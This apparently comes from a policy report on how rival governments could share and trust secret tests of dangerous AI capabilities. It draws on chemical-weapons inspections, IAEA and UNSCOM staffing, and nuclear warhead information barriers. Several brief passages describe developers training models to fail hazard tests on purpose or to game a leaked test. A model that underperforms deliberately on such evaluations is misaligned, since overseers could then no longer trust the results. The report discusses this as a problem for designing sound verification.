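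A state that regularly reports test results should choose their form before it runs the test, and use the same form for every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that researchers who find that a model has crossed a threshold may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for a single study, but if a government publishes exact scores for nine harmless models and a vague paragraph about the tenth, everyone will guess that the tenth crossed a threshold.

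### Score, band or verdict

The yeast model scored 66% on 200 questions, but this does not establish that it exceeds the 60% pass mark. The questions are only a sample of those the institute could have asked, and another 200 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200, or about 3.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 59% to 73%, which includes the pass mark. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several questions may depend on the same fact.

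A statistician on the other side could still argue in good faith that a score of 66%, or 132 of 200 questions, shows the model is above the 60% mark. If the model's true rate were exactly 60%, it would have just under a 5% chance of getting 132 or more questions right, so the score is just significant by a one-sided test, which asks only whether the model is above the mark. A lawyer could also argue that significance is irrelevant, because the agreement refers to the score on these 200 questions and 66 is more than 60. Each position is defensible, so the parties should choose one before anyone has a score to defend.

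More questions would narrow the interval, but the number needed to raise its lower end to 60% increases quickly as the score approaches 60%. About 240 questions would be enough with a score of 66%, but nearly 2,300 would be needed with a score of 62%. Few governments will write that many secret questions on a single topic such as yeast.

The institute could publish the exact score, a band or a verdict of "above" or "below". Exact scores are the easiest for other states to check, because a rival with its own yeast test can run it on the same public models and see whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. But exact scores also make it easier for a developer to cheat by submitting slightly different versions of a model and seeing which changes lower the score.

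Sharing only a verdict reveals the least, but it makes 61% look the same as 99%. It also hides uncertainty about the result. Other states would see the yeast model listed as "above" but could not tell that two more wrong answers per hundred would have changed little, while seven more would have changed the verdict.

Bands are a reasonable compromise if their limits reflect sampling error. With 200 questions and a 95% interval, a model with 106 or fewer correct answers is clearly below 60%, and one with 134 or more is clearly above it. The institute could report scores in between, including the yeast model's 132, as too close to call. It would publish the limits and the number of questions in advance, and give the exact score only to close allies.

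The agreement would have to decide what happens to a model in the middle band, since developers will otherwise aim for it. The obvious answer is to test the model on a second set of unseen questions, count the two sets together, and limit retests, because a developer with unlimited attempts will eventually get a lucky score. If the result is still unclear, the parties could treat the model as covered. That would give a developer a reason to make its model clearly safe, but training the model to do badly on tests about yeast might be easier.

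## Choosing and clearing foreign evaluators

Officials in Washington or Beijing may doubt the result of Britain's yeast test, however it is reported, if only British staff were present, and they may ask to send their own evaluators. Britain then has to decide which foreigners may read the questions, and the other governments have to decide whether they trust the people Britain is willing to admit.

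### What a security clearance covers

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Investigators look into the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and for higher levels they may interview neighbours and former colleagues. The investigation often takes months.

A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read a classified document. The holder must also need the document for their work, a requirement officials call need-to-know. Many documents also carry a nationality caveat, which limits readers by citizenship. American officials write NOFORN on material that no foreigner may see, and "REL TO" with a list of countries on material they may share with those governments.

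A security clearance is valid only with the government that issued it and any others that have agreed to recognise it. These agreements usually do not cover international officials. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the situation at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its employees have no formal vetting or clearance, and its inspectors typically include citizens of more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons. Each country could vet its own citizens, but the United States and China would not accept each other's assurances that their inspectors were reliable.

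Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, also describes a way round the problem. In the 1990s the United States flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for UN inspectors and gave them the photographs, marked "Secret: Releasable UNSCOM/IAEA". (UNSCOM was the UN commission in charge of disarming Iraq.) The inspectors had to keep the photographs in a safe, make no copies, and show them only to colleagues with a need to know. A government can therefore release a particular secret to an international body without clearing the body's staff. But the photographs were of Iraq, while the questions in an American nuclear test would contain America's own weapons secrets, which the Atomic Energy Act gives officials much less freedom to share.

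### Accepting and refusing inspectors

International inspectorates mostly manage without clearances. They use designation, in which the organisation proposes inspectors by name and each state accepts or refuses them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, every member receives the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A member has 30 days to refuse an inspector in writing, with or without a reason, and anyone it does not refuse counts as accepted. It can object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once it is notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general refers the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

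The IAEA depends more on consent. Under its standard agreement, a state must accept each inspector before the agency can designate them, and it can withdraw its acceptance at any time. The agency's Board of Governors can consider repeated refusals that hinder inspections.

Designation is a much weaker check than clearance, because a state that accepts an inspector's name has only found no reason to object. This is usually good enough at a chemical plant, where escorts can limit what the inspector sees. It is less reassuring when she has to read 200 test questions about yeast, because she will remember some of them after she returns home.

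Chemical inspectors also have diplomatic privileges that would be awkward in an AI test. The host may not seize their papers, and it cannot prosecute them unless the director-general waives their immunity. A government that shows foreigners its secret questions will want to keep their notes in the building and be able to punish leaks. Negotiators could perhaps keep the protection against arrest, which evaluators need to report unwelcome results, but let evaluators take notes only on the host's computers.

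Iran showed in September 2023 how a state can misuse the right to refuse inspectors. It withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, having recently removed another. *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) put the loss at about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Grossi, the agency's director general, condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted it. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023), Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, a reason unrelated to the inspectors' conduct. VOA reported that in November Grossi was still calling it a "very serious blow" to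 the agency's work.

Iran damaged the agency's work by excluding some of the inspectors who knew most about enrichment, though it did not throw the agency out and the other inspectors could carry on. If an AI agreement guarantees only a minimum number of evaluators, a state can use the same tactic to exclude the most knowledgeable ones.

### The Libyan bomb documents

In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme. The programme's papers included drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, which had come from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The IAEA needed to know whether Libya had acted on them. Someone had to read the designs to know what to look for, but most of the agency's inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons, and the agency was supposed to stop such designs from spreading.

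Kelley reports that the member states agreed to give this task to two suitably cleared inspectors from two nuclear-weapon states. The two read the documents and used what they learned to search for the means to build the device. The originals went to the United States in late January 2004 under an IAEA seal, which would show whether anyone had opened the container. The IAEA reported in August that forensic specialists were examining the documents to find out when they were printed and where the paper came from.

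The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) lists 18 sites that the agency inspected in January and 11 in April, one of them for the second time. They included universities, a welding institute and a vast irrigation project that published reports had linked to weapons. Some had useful machine tools, but none had a dedicated capability to produce weapon components. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) concluded that Libya could not design or make such components, and found no signs of work on developing a weapon.

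An international body once restricted a task by nationality, and its other members had to judge a conclusion that rested partly on documents they could not read. States could do the same with a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge. Two evaluators from different nuclear powers would read the questions and tell everyone else whether the test was sound. Using evaluators from two states helps because each can contradict the other.

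The Libyan case was easier in one important respect, because the designs were not secrets that a state wanted to keep from the inspectors. By contrast, if an American and a Chinese evaluator read an American nuclear test together, China learns something about American weapons knowledge. The seal protected only the documents that Libya had handed over. Libya said it had never had any others, which the IAEA admitted was practically impossible to prove or disprove. By 2008 the agency had found that some of the network's weapon design information existed in electronic form, which is much easier to copy than a box of paper.

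The agency also cannot count on employing the right people. When it examined South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons programme in 1993, it happened to employ one vetted weapons engineer, Kelley. It kept the inspection reports within a small circle in Vienna, later lost the files on the team's daily work, and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. By then the inspectors had retired or died, or soon would. If only two people may read an AI test, the parties should decide in advance who will keep their notes, because otherwise nobody will be able to compare next year's test with this one.

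### UNSCOM and the spies

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments. According to an article republished by the Global Policy Forum, it recruited inspectors from more than 40 countries and had no means of checking them. Kelley writes that nearly all the Americans on the nuclear teams came from intelligence units of the US Energy Department. Intelligence officers from several Western countries briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq and debriefed them when they left.

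These inspectors were good at the job. The IAEA, which ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq, had no experts of its own on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It borrowed them from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and they arrived knowing the serial numbers of manufacturing machines that suppliers had delivered to Iraq. In September 1991 a team that was about 90% American raided two office buildings and took reports that explicitly described the Iraqi nuclear weapons programme.

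But some of the Americans were apparently also spying for their own government. The Los Angeles Times' *Spies' Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002) cites former inspectors who said that undercover agents working with the UN teams had planted a listening device in Baghdad in 1998. The device picked up Saddam Hussein's telephone calls and sent them to the National Security Agency, hidden in other UN data. The journalist Barton Gellman reported that Washington had concealed another eavesdropping system in the UN's remote cameras without telling either of UNSCOM's successive chairmen, a Swede and an Australian, though his sources said that the CIA had informed their American deputy.

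CBS News quoted a US official who denied that Washington had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM for "regime-change activities" in Iraq, which is a much narrower denial than saying it had not spied.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A UN panel then recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in 1999.

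Some senior inspectors later wanted to stop passing any information to governments. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Overreacting to Accusations of Spying on Iraq*, thought this short-sighted. They argued that inspectors need to share key findings with governments under a controlled procedure, because governments give them useful information in return.

An AI test would face the same dilemma. A Chinese biologist who cannot consult her colleagues at home may miss a mistake in the yeast questions. If she can consult them, Britain has in effect shown the questions to China. A workable compromise might let her send written queries home after the British have read them, but she could not then ask about anything her own government considers secret.

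### Four ways to staff a test

There are four obvious ways to choose evaluators for a secret AI test. The times in the table are rough estimates because governments have little experience with the last two.

| Evaluators | What this protects | Who will distrust it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the host state only | All the test material, and the weights of a domestic model | Every other party | Days or weeks with cleared staff, months if they need new clearances |
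| Cleared staff from allies as well | The material from rivals, but not from the allies | Rivals | Weeks under an existing agreement, a year or more if a nuclear test needs a new one |
| A small multinational group that every party accepts | The parts that each member does not need to see | Intelligence services on all sides, and states with nobody in the group | Perhaps a year to set up, then weeks for each test |
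| International staff who see only the results | All the questions and answers | Anyone who suspects that the host wrote a bad test or rigged it | Weeks, since nobody needs a clearance |

A team of host-state citizens is the safest choice for nuclear questions, but foreigners have little reason to believe its findings. The United States initially offered its own nuclear emergency team for the inspections in Iraq. According to Kelley, the team did not go because it was too big and expensive, and because a large all-American team would not have been credible. In biology, excluding foreigners may also deprive the host of expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a recent paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them. Its authors worked in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, so a rule admitting only Americans would have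 excluded part of the team.

Including allied countries brings in some of these people, although an American host may need licences for them under the deemed-export rule. Allied participation makes the result more credible to friendly governments but does little to convince a rival government, which will see one side checking its own work.

The multinational group is the most attractive arrangement for rivals and the hardest to set up. Requiring a full clearance from every party would be unrealistic. A Chinese scientist who applied for an American clearance would have to tell American investigators about her debts, relatives and foreign friends, which would help anyone trying to recruit or blackmail her. Americans have reason to worry about giving China the same information. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records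 on some 21.5 million people. "Cleared by all parties" would therefore have to mean that each government vets its own nominees and none of the others objects. That may be enough for hazardous unclassified material, but it would not satisfy US law on nuclear secrets.

International staff who see only results can check that the host counted correctly and used the same pass mark for every model, but they cannot tell whether the questions were any good, so the most important doubts remain. This arrangement is easy to set up, and it is probably the only one that a worldwide agency could use for nuclear tests.

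### Choosing a team of six

Suppose Britain, the United States and China agree that a team of six will run the yeast test. The team needs two experts on growing yeast, one on drying it, two specialists in getting a model to perform at its best, and a statistician. Each government nominates four people and may refuse two of the 12 nominees. If they refuse six different people, exactly six remain.

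That works only if the refusals leave at least one expert on each step. If the list contains only two experts on drying, any one government can strike out both, leaving the team with nobody to judge answers about that step. A government whose own model is unusually good at drying yeast would have a strong reason to do so.

In the worst case, all six refusals fall on one speciality. The list therefore needs six spare people in each speciality, making 30 names altogether, to guarantee that every place is filled. The governments can shorten it by agreeing that nobody may refuse more than one person in the same speciality. Each speciality can then lose at most three people, so 18 names are enough.

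| Speciality | Places on the team | Names needed if refusals are unrestricted | Names needed with one refusal per speciality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing yeast | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Drying yeast | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Getting the best from the model | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Statistics | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 30 | 18 |

If each government had 30 days to respond to each new nominee, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the governments used their six refusals one after another, forming the team could take seven rounds, or 210 days. Developers usually want their evaluations finished within weeks. The governments should therefore agree on the list before there is a model to test, make all their refusals in the same 30 days, and freeze the list once a developer submits a model. They should not have to give reasons for a refusal, because an honest reason might reveal how a government knows that a nominee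 works for an intelligence service.

The six members do not all need to see the same material. The three yeast experts need the questions, the answer key and the model's replies. The two specialists in working with models need the questions and replies but not the key, and the statistician needs only the marks. Britain might therefore offer China the statistician's place and one of the two model specialists' places. The Chinese members could then confirm that the team had tried hard and counted the marks correctly, but they would have to rely on British and American biologists to judge which answers were right.

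China would probably ask for one of the biologists' places instead. Britain could reasonably agree, subject to any export licence, since none of the yeast material is classified and Chinese biologists probably know most of it already. Britain could not make the same offer for a test about the croissant.

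## How chemical weapons inspectors share hazardous reference data

Rival countries rarely share hazardous data, but they already do so through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW keeps a library of measurements for recognising nerve agents and thousands of related chemicals. Its inspectors take part of the library into factories in countries that distrust each other, and American and Russian chemists help check what goes into it. The library is probably the closest working precedent for a shared test of dangerous AI abilities.

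### What the library contains

Most entries in the library, the OPCW Central Analytical Database, come from two instruments that work together. A gas chromatograph sends a sample through a long, thin tube, which some chemicals pass through faster than others. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, breaks them up and sorts the fragments by mass, producing a pattern called a mass spectrum. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) explains that chemists identify a substance by comparing its spectrum with a large database of known ones.

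A mass spectrum lists the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks up a chemical's molecules. If instruments break up every sample in the same way, an inspector with the list can recognise the chemical from its fragments, but nobody could make the chemical from the list alone.

A laboratory that submits a spectrum must also give the chemical's name, structure and formula, and the settings of its instrument. The form, which the OPCW (2024) published with its procedures, has no field for how to make the chemical. A trained chemist can see from the structure which molecule to aim for, but for most entries this reveals little, because the Convention's schedules, which list weapons agents and their ingredients, are public.

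The OPCW's laboratory and a worldwide network of designated laboratories produce the data, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. A Validation Group of outside experts then checks each entry. At least three specialists in the relevant technique must approve it in writing, and they must resolve disagreements by consensus. The group sends accepted entries to the director-general, who proposes them to the Executive Council, where member states make the final decision. In a November 2025 report, the OPCW (2025) listed specialists from the United States, Russia and Germany. The group held its sixty-second meeting in September 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

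In May 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported that the group had validated some data on unlisted chemicals but had not recommended them for the database. AI evaluators could also make these two decisions separately. Experts would judge whether a yeast question has a correct answer, and governments would judge whether it belongs in the shared test.

For one type of spectrum, the laboratory must also send a second spectrum, of an ordinary industrial chemical, measured under the same conditions, so that evaluators can see whether the instrument was working normally. A state that reports an AI test result could likewise report the score of one agreed public model, tested in the same way.

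The current release of the database, version 28, dates from January 2026. The OPCW (2026) told member states that they could collect a copy on a DVD or USB stick from two of its buildings, or ask for a download. By about 2014 the database covered more than 5,000 chemicals. The OPCW has updated it since, but gave no new total in the January announcement.

### Hiding a factory's secrets from the inspectors

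Factory owners have their own reason to fear chemical analysis. A sample from their pipes may contain a dozen substances, and a competitor could work out a secret process from a full list of them.

Inspectors can therefore use software that hides most of what their instrument detects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Commerce Department bulletin, calls it "blinding" software. The program separates the overlapping signals from the sample, compares each one with the database, and identifies a chemical if the match is better than 80%. Only the chemical the inspectors are looking for appears in the final result. The instrument can detect a few parts per million, but it does not measure how much of the chemical is present.

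Suppose a sample contains eleven secret ingredients and perhaps one listed chemical. Without restrictions, the inspectors could compare every signal with large general libraries and learn much of the recipe. In restricted mode, they see only the name of the listed chemical, if it is detected. A selection program also lets them load only part of the database, and they may use the entries on unlisted chemicals only if the inspected state agrees.

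This protection weakens the test. The OPCW acknowledges that restricted mode can prevent its chemists from identifying everything in a sample. It regards false positives, in which the analysis reports a listed chemical that isn't there, as the biggest problem with chemical analysis. Restricted mode probably makes them harder to rule out, since the obvious way to check a doubtful match is to look at the rest of the sample.

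### One inspection from start to finish

The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains to British factories what to expect. Suppose a factory uses a Schedule 2 chemical, which has limited commercial uses and could also serve as a weapon or an ingredient of one.

1. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice. It usually sends two to four inspectors, or up to six if they will take samples, all of whom Britain has already accepted.
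2. British officials check the inspectors' passports against their written instructions, and their sealed equipment against a list of approved items.
3. The company has up to three hours to explain the site. It gives the inspectors a room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave it empty.
4. The inspectors visit the production plants, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They may watch staff operate the equipment but do not operate it themselves.
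5. They go through three years of records on production, purchases, sales and waste, and calculate whether any of the chemical is missing.
6. On some inspections they ask for a sample. Factory staff take it while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors divide it into eight portions. They analyse two on the spot, give one to the host government and keep five in reserve.
7. Before the analysis, they run a known mixture through the instrument to check that it works, and then clean solvent to check for contamination. They run the known mixture again at the end of the day.
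8. Within 24 hours of finishing, they write a preliminary report. The company can point out mistakes and sensitive details before the inspectors and the British officials sign it.
9. British officials check that the inspectors' hard drives have been wiped and that they are taking nothing away without the company's consent. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

The inspection can take up to 96 hours, plus the day for the report. An AI evaluation could follow much the same sequence, including the controls in step 7. The foreign evaluators would give the model the same harmless questions, with known scores, at the start and end to check that nobody had tampered with the testing software.

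If on-site analysis is inconclusive, the OPCW can send the reserve portions to at least two designated laboratories. It does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. But American law forbids sending samples from American factories to laboratories abroad. In 2006 the country had two designated laboratories, one run by the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. Other states would therefore have had to trust two institutions that work for the American government to settle a dispute about an American factory. If governments also forbid sending model weights abroad, foreign evaluators will need to be present when the test runs, as OPCW inspectors are during on-site analysis.

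### The confidentiality rules

The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs and restricts access to staff who need to know it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about it. Employees may not reveal what they learn, even after they leave, and they sign individual secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends.

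AI test questions will probably be too easy for new models after five years, but the answer key's instructions for growing the yeast will still work.

The detailed rules are in a policy that the OPCW (2017) revised in November 2017. It has three levels.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | General reports on the results of inspections |
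| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and unpublished production technology |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, the results of their analysis, and plans of a site |

The state that provides information chooses its classification level, and nobody can lower it without that state's written consent. But the state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. If the inspectors have consulted the state and still consider a fact relevant to compliance, the state cannot keep that fact out of their preliminary findings. An AI agreement would need the same rule, because otherwise a government could classify any score it disliked.

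All member states routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on inspections, even when these are confidential. Confidential information can go to outsiders if the state concerned consents. Otherwise, the Executive Council or the member states' annual conference decides. The director-general must also confirm that the recipient can protect the information, and can limit access to the length of a meeting or to a display on a screen. A screen display would be a sensible way to show a few yeast questions to a doubtful government.

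If a member state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate. The director-general can suspend or discipline the employees responsible and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. A special commission considers disputes between a member state and the OPCW. However, the annex frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a state whose secret leaks cannot claim compensation from the organisation. Governments may accept that for a factory's process diagrams, but they would find it much harder to accept for nuclear test questions.

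### Managed access

During an inspection, a factory can hide things unrelated to chemical weapons, a practice the British guide calls managed access. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers, log out of computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. They can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a building, filing cabinet or set of documents, and the company redacts unrelated secrets from the documents before the inspectors read them. The OPCW also provides for inspectors to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, in case they carry off traces of a secret chemical.

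The guide advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because a factory that covers everything will look guilty. If a company withholds so many records or closes off so many areas that the inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, they record an "uncertainty". Uncertainties are very rare, and they attract a lot of attention because they suggest to every other member state that the inspected state may be breaking the Convention.

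Random selection would work well for AI tests. Britain could let a Chinese biologist read only 20 of the 200 yeast questions, which she would pick at random. If one question in ten were badly written, she would have an 89% chance of finding at least one bad question, or 66% if she picked only ten. Britain could not prepare by polishing a few examples, because it would not know which questions she would pick. Before a Chinese model took the test, Britain would have to replace the questions she had read.

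### The Novichok gap

Inspectors can only use the database to identify chemicals that somebody has submitted and the member states have approved. Its most serious gap concerned the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, exposed it in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The agents were already illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is scheduled. But inspectors look for scheduled chemicals in routine inspections, and the Novichoks were not on the schedules.

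It is hard to document how far governments deliberately kept these agents unlisted. In a leaked 2009 cable, the US reportedly told its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book. That suggests a policy of silence, but it doesn't prove that any government was holding back spectra it could have submitted. Governments also had a defensible reason for silence, because the schedules are public and listing the agents would have confirmed to anyone planning an attack that the agents were worth making.

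In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the OPCW gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report to member states. The Executive Council discussed the attack in private that April, according to Verdict. On 27 November 2019 the member states agreed two sets of additions to the Convention's schedules, which took effect in June 2020. *Looking ahead adapting verification* (2024) describes these additions as the only update to the schedules since the Convention came into force in 1997.

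The additions covered many related chemicals. In *Handbook on Chemicals*, India's National Authority CWC counts 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals in the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook. The current database includes data on the additions, but the decision to list them came 27 years after Mirzayanov's first disclosure.

A shared AI test would probably develop a similar gap. If British intelligence discovered a new way to make the yeast more dangerous, officials would hesitate to put it in a question that China would read. The shared test would then cover only familiar dangers, and a model that knew the new method could pass.

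No rule can force a state to reveal something that others don't know it has. A more practical remedy is to let any state demand a closer examination of a particular model without having to reveal everything it knows. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, with only 12 hours' notice. According to the UK National Authority, no state has ever requested one. States may be equally reluctant to challenge each other's AI models, especially if they expect a challenge in return.

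### Which parts of an AI test resemble a spectrum

Governments can share spectra because recognising a nerve agent is much easier than making one. Some parts of an AI test are similar, such as the flag in a hacking challenge, which proves that the model broke in without explaining how. But an answer key to the yeast questions may be the instructions that the governments want to keep from amateurs.

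| Part of an AI test | Nearest equivalent in chemical inspections | Can rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| List of subjects | The public schedules | Yes, in broad terms |
| Flag in a hacking challenge | A spectrum | Yes, but the developer must not see it before the test |
| Warning signs of a dangerous conversation | A rough spectrum | Perhaps, if they do not show exactly where the danger begins |
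| Pass mark | The 80% match | Yes |
| Questions | A list of the steps that chemists find difficult | Only if the rivals already know the subject |
| Answer key and grading guide | A production method, which the database leaves out | No, if they teach the dangerous step |
| Model's transcripts | Everything in the factory's sample | No, only the result |
| Threat information | Knowledge of an unlisted agent | No |

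Chemical inspectors can also share their test in advance more safely than AI evaluators can. American officials will install the database on a factory's own instrument before an inspection if the company asks for help. They also suggest that the factory analyse a sample from the same point before the inspectors do. This does little harm, because a nerve agent breaks into the same fragments however often the factory runs the analysis. But a developer with a copy of the AI test could train its model to fail. The flag must therefore stay hidden until the test is over, even though it reveals as little about weapons as a spectrum does.

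Restricted mode is easier to copy. A program could compare a model's output with the hidden flags, or mark multiple-choice answers, and show foreign evaluators only the total. This would hide both the answers and any dangerous information the model produced. Nuclear inspectors have designed equipment for warheads, called information barriers, on the same principle. Free-text answers about yeast are harder because the person or program marking them needs the answer key.

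Like the OPCW chemists, the evaluators would also see too little to explain an odd result. A low total might only mean that the model refused most of the questions, so the program should also show the number of refusals.

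## What nuclear warhead inspection teaches about hiding measurements

Past American and Russian treaties limited deployed nuclear weapons, and inspectors could check compliance by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Under a treaty that also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need to check the warheads themselves. Otherwise a country could hand over convincing fakes for dismantlement and keep the real ones.

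Inspectors can check whether an object is a real warhead by measuring the radiation that comes out of it or passes through it, but a measurement good enough to expose a fake also reveals what the warhead contains and how its parts fit together. No owner would agree to reveal that, and revealing it to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the 1990s, physicists have looked for ways to convince an inspector without showing her the measurement. A government that wants foreigners to believe a secret test score has much the same problem.

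### Attributes and templates

In an attribute check, the inspector learns whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a known warhead of the same type.

An attribute check tests whether an object meets agreed thresholds. If the warhead were a croissant, the check might confirm that a closed box contains at least 20 grams of butter, and a lump of butter would pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which fakes will pass. A template check would compare the box with one holding a genuine croissant, so the lump of butter would fail. Template checks can also distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that nobody has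 removed any nuclear material.

Template checks are difficult because inspectors must first find a genuine warhead to compare with. They could pick one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, but they would have to keep track of it until the last comparison. Negotiators have mostly preferred attribute checks, partly because these don't need a classified reference object.

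### Who supplies the equipment

Both checks measure something secret. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, compares it with the agreed limits or the template, and shows only a green or red light.

The owner needs certification, which is assurance that the equipment reveals nothing except the colour of the light. The inspector needs authentication, which is assurance that the light reflects a real measurement of the object in front of her. If the owner supplies the equipment, it could contain a few lines of code that turn the light green whatever is in the box. If the inspector supplies it, it could contain a hidden memory chip that records the warhead's radiation. The owner would probably refuse to let her take the equipment home afterwards, so she could not check whether he had tampered with it.

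Designing the equipment jointly helps, because both sides then know what should be inside it. But between inspections it usually stays with the owner, who has plenty of time to alter it.

A partial remedy is to let the inspector choose which unit to use. Suppose the owner provides ten identical units, and she picks one to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If he has rigged one unit, she has a 90% chance of taking it home, and if he has rigged more than one, she is certain to take at least one. She still has to recognise a rigged unit, and alterations inside a modern chip are hard to find.

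Even a pass/fail light that works correctly can reveal too much if the inspector can change the limits. If she could reset the minimum mass and measure again, halving the range of possible masses each time, ten measurements would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits beforehand.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency's inspectors to monitor material from nuclear weapons while its form was still secret. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* four levels of ambition that the parties considered, from monitoring only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second, in which inspectors would check secret plutonium objects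 without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. Establishing that would have required trusted templates.

The parties first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up anything secret. They found none, so they settled on checking three attributes from behind information barriers. The object had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as in American and Russian weapons), and its mass had to exceed a minimum agreed for each site.

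By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model legal text and had largely settled the arrangements for starting work at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. In 2002 the joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. The group was judging its own system, which the parties never put into service.

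The main obstacle was political. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn attention away from the project, and the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors had been. Shea later wrote that they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept developing the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

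### The British and Norwegian exercises

Britain and Norway began researching warhead inspection together in 2007, the first such collaboration between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles to avoid leaking weapons secrets. In the June 2009 exercise, which Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described to other treaty members, Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

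The two countries jointly designed an information barrier, and each built one. Each had a radiation detector and an electronic unit that showed a red or green light and then deleted its data. The unit had replaceable modules made from ordinary commercial parts, so an inspector could ask the owner to swap any module and then examine the one taken out.

Both units worked in the exercise. But Norway, as the host, supplied the equipment used in the dismantlement building, and the inspectors did not authenticate it. The exercise therefore tested whether a barrier could work, but not whether suspicious inspectors would have reason to trust it.

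In December 2010 the countries held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway now playing the inspectors. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering information. They would not provide plans of the building or discuss how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge how well the detector would work or whether the host could fool it, and they left without fully understanding the site. Foreign AI evaluators would be in a similar position if they saw a verdict but could not find out how the host had loaded the model onto the test computer.

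The team improved the barrier and tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) called it a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. There was also no real treaty to use it under, only the one between Torland and Luvania, the fictional countries in the project's exercises.

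### Proving a match without measuring the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret measurement at all, so they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced such proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

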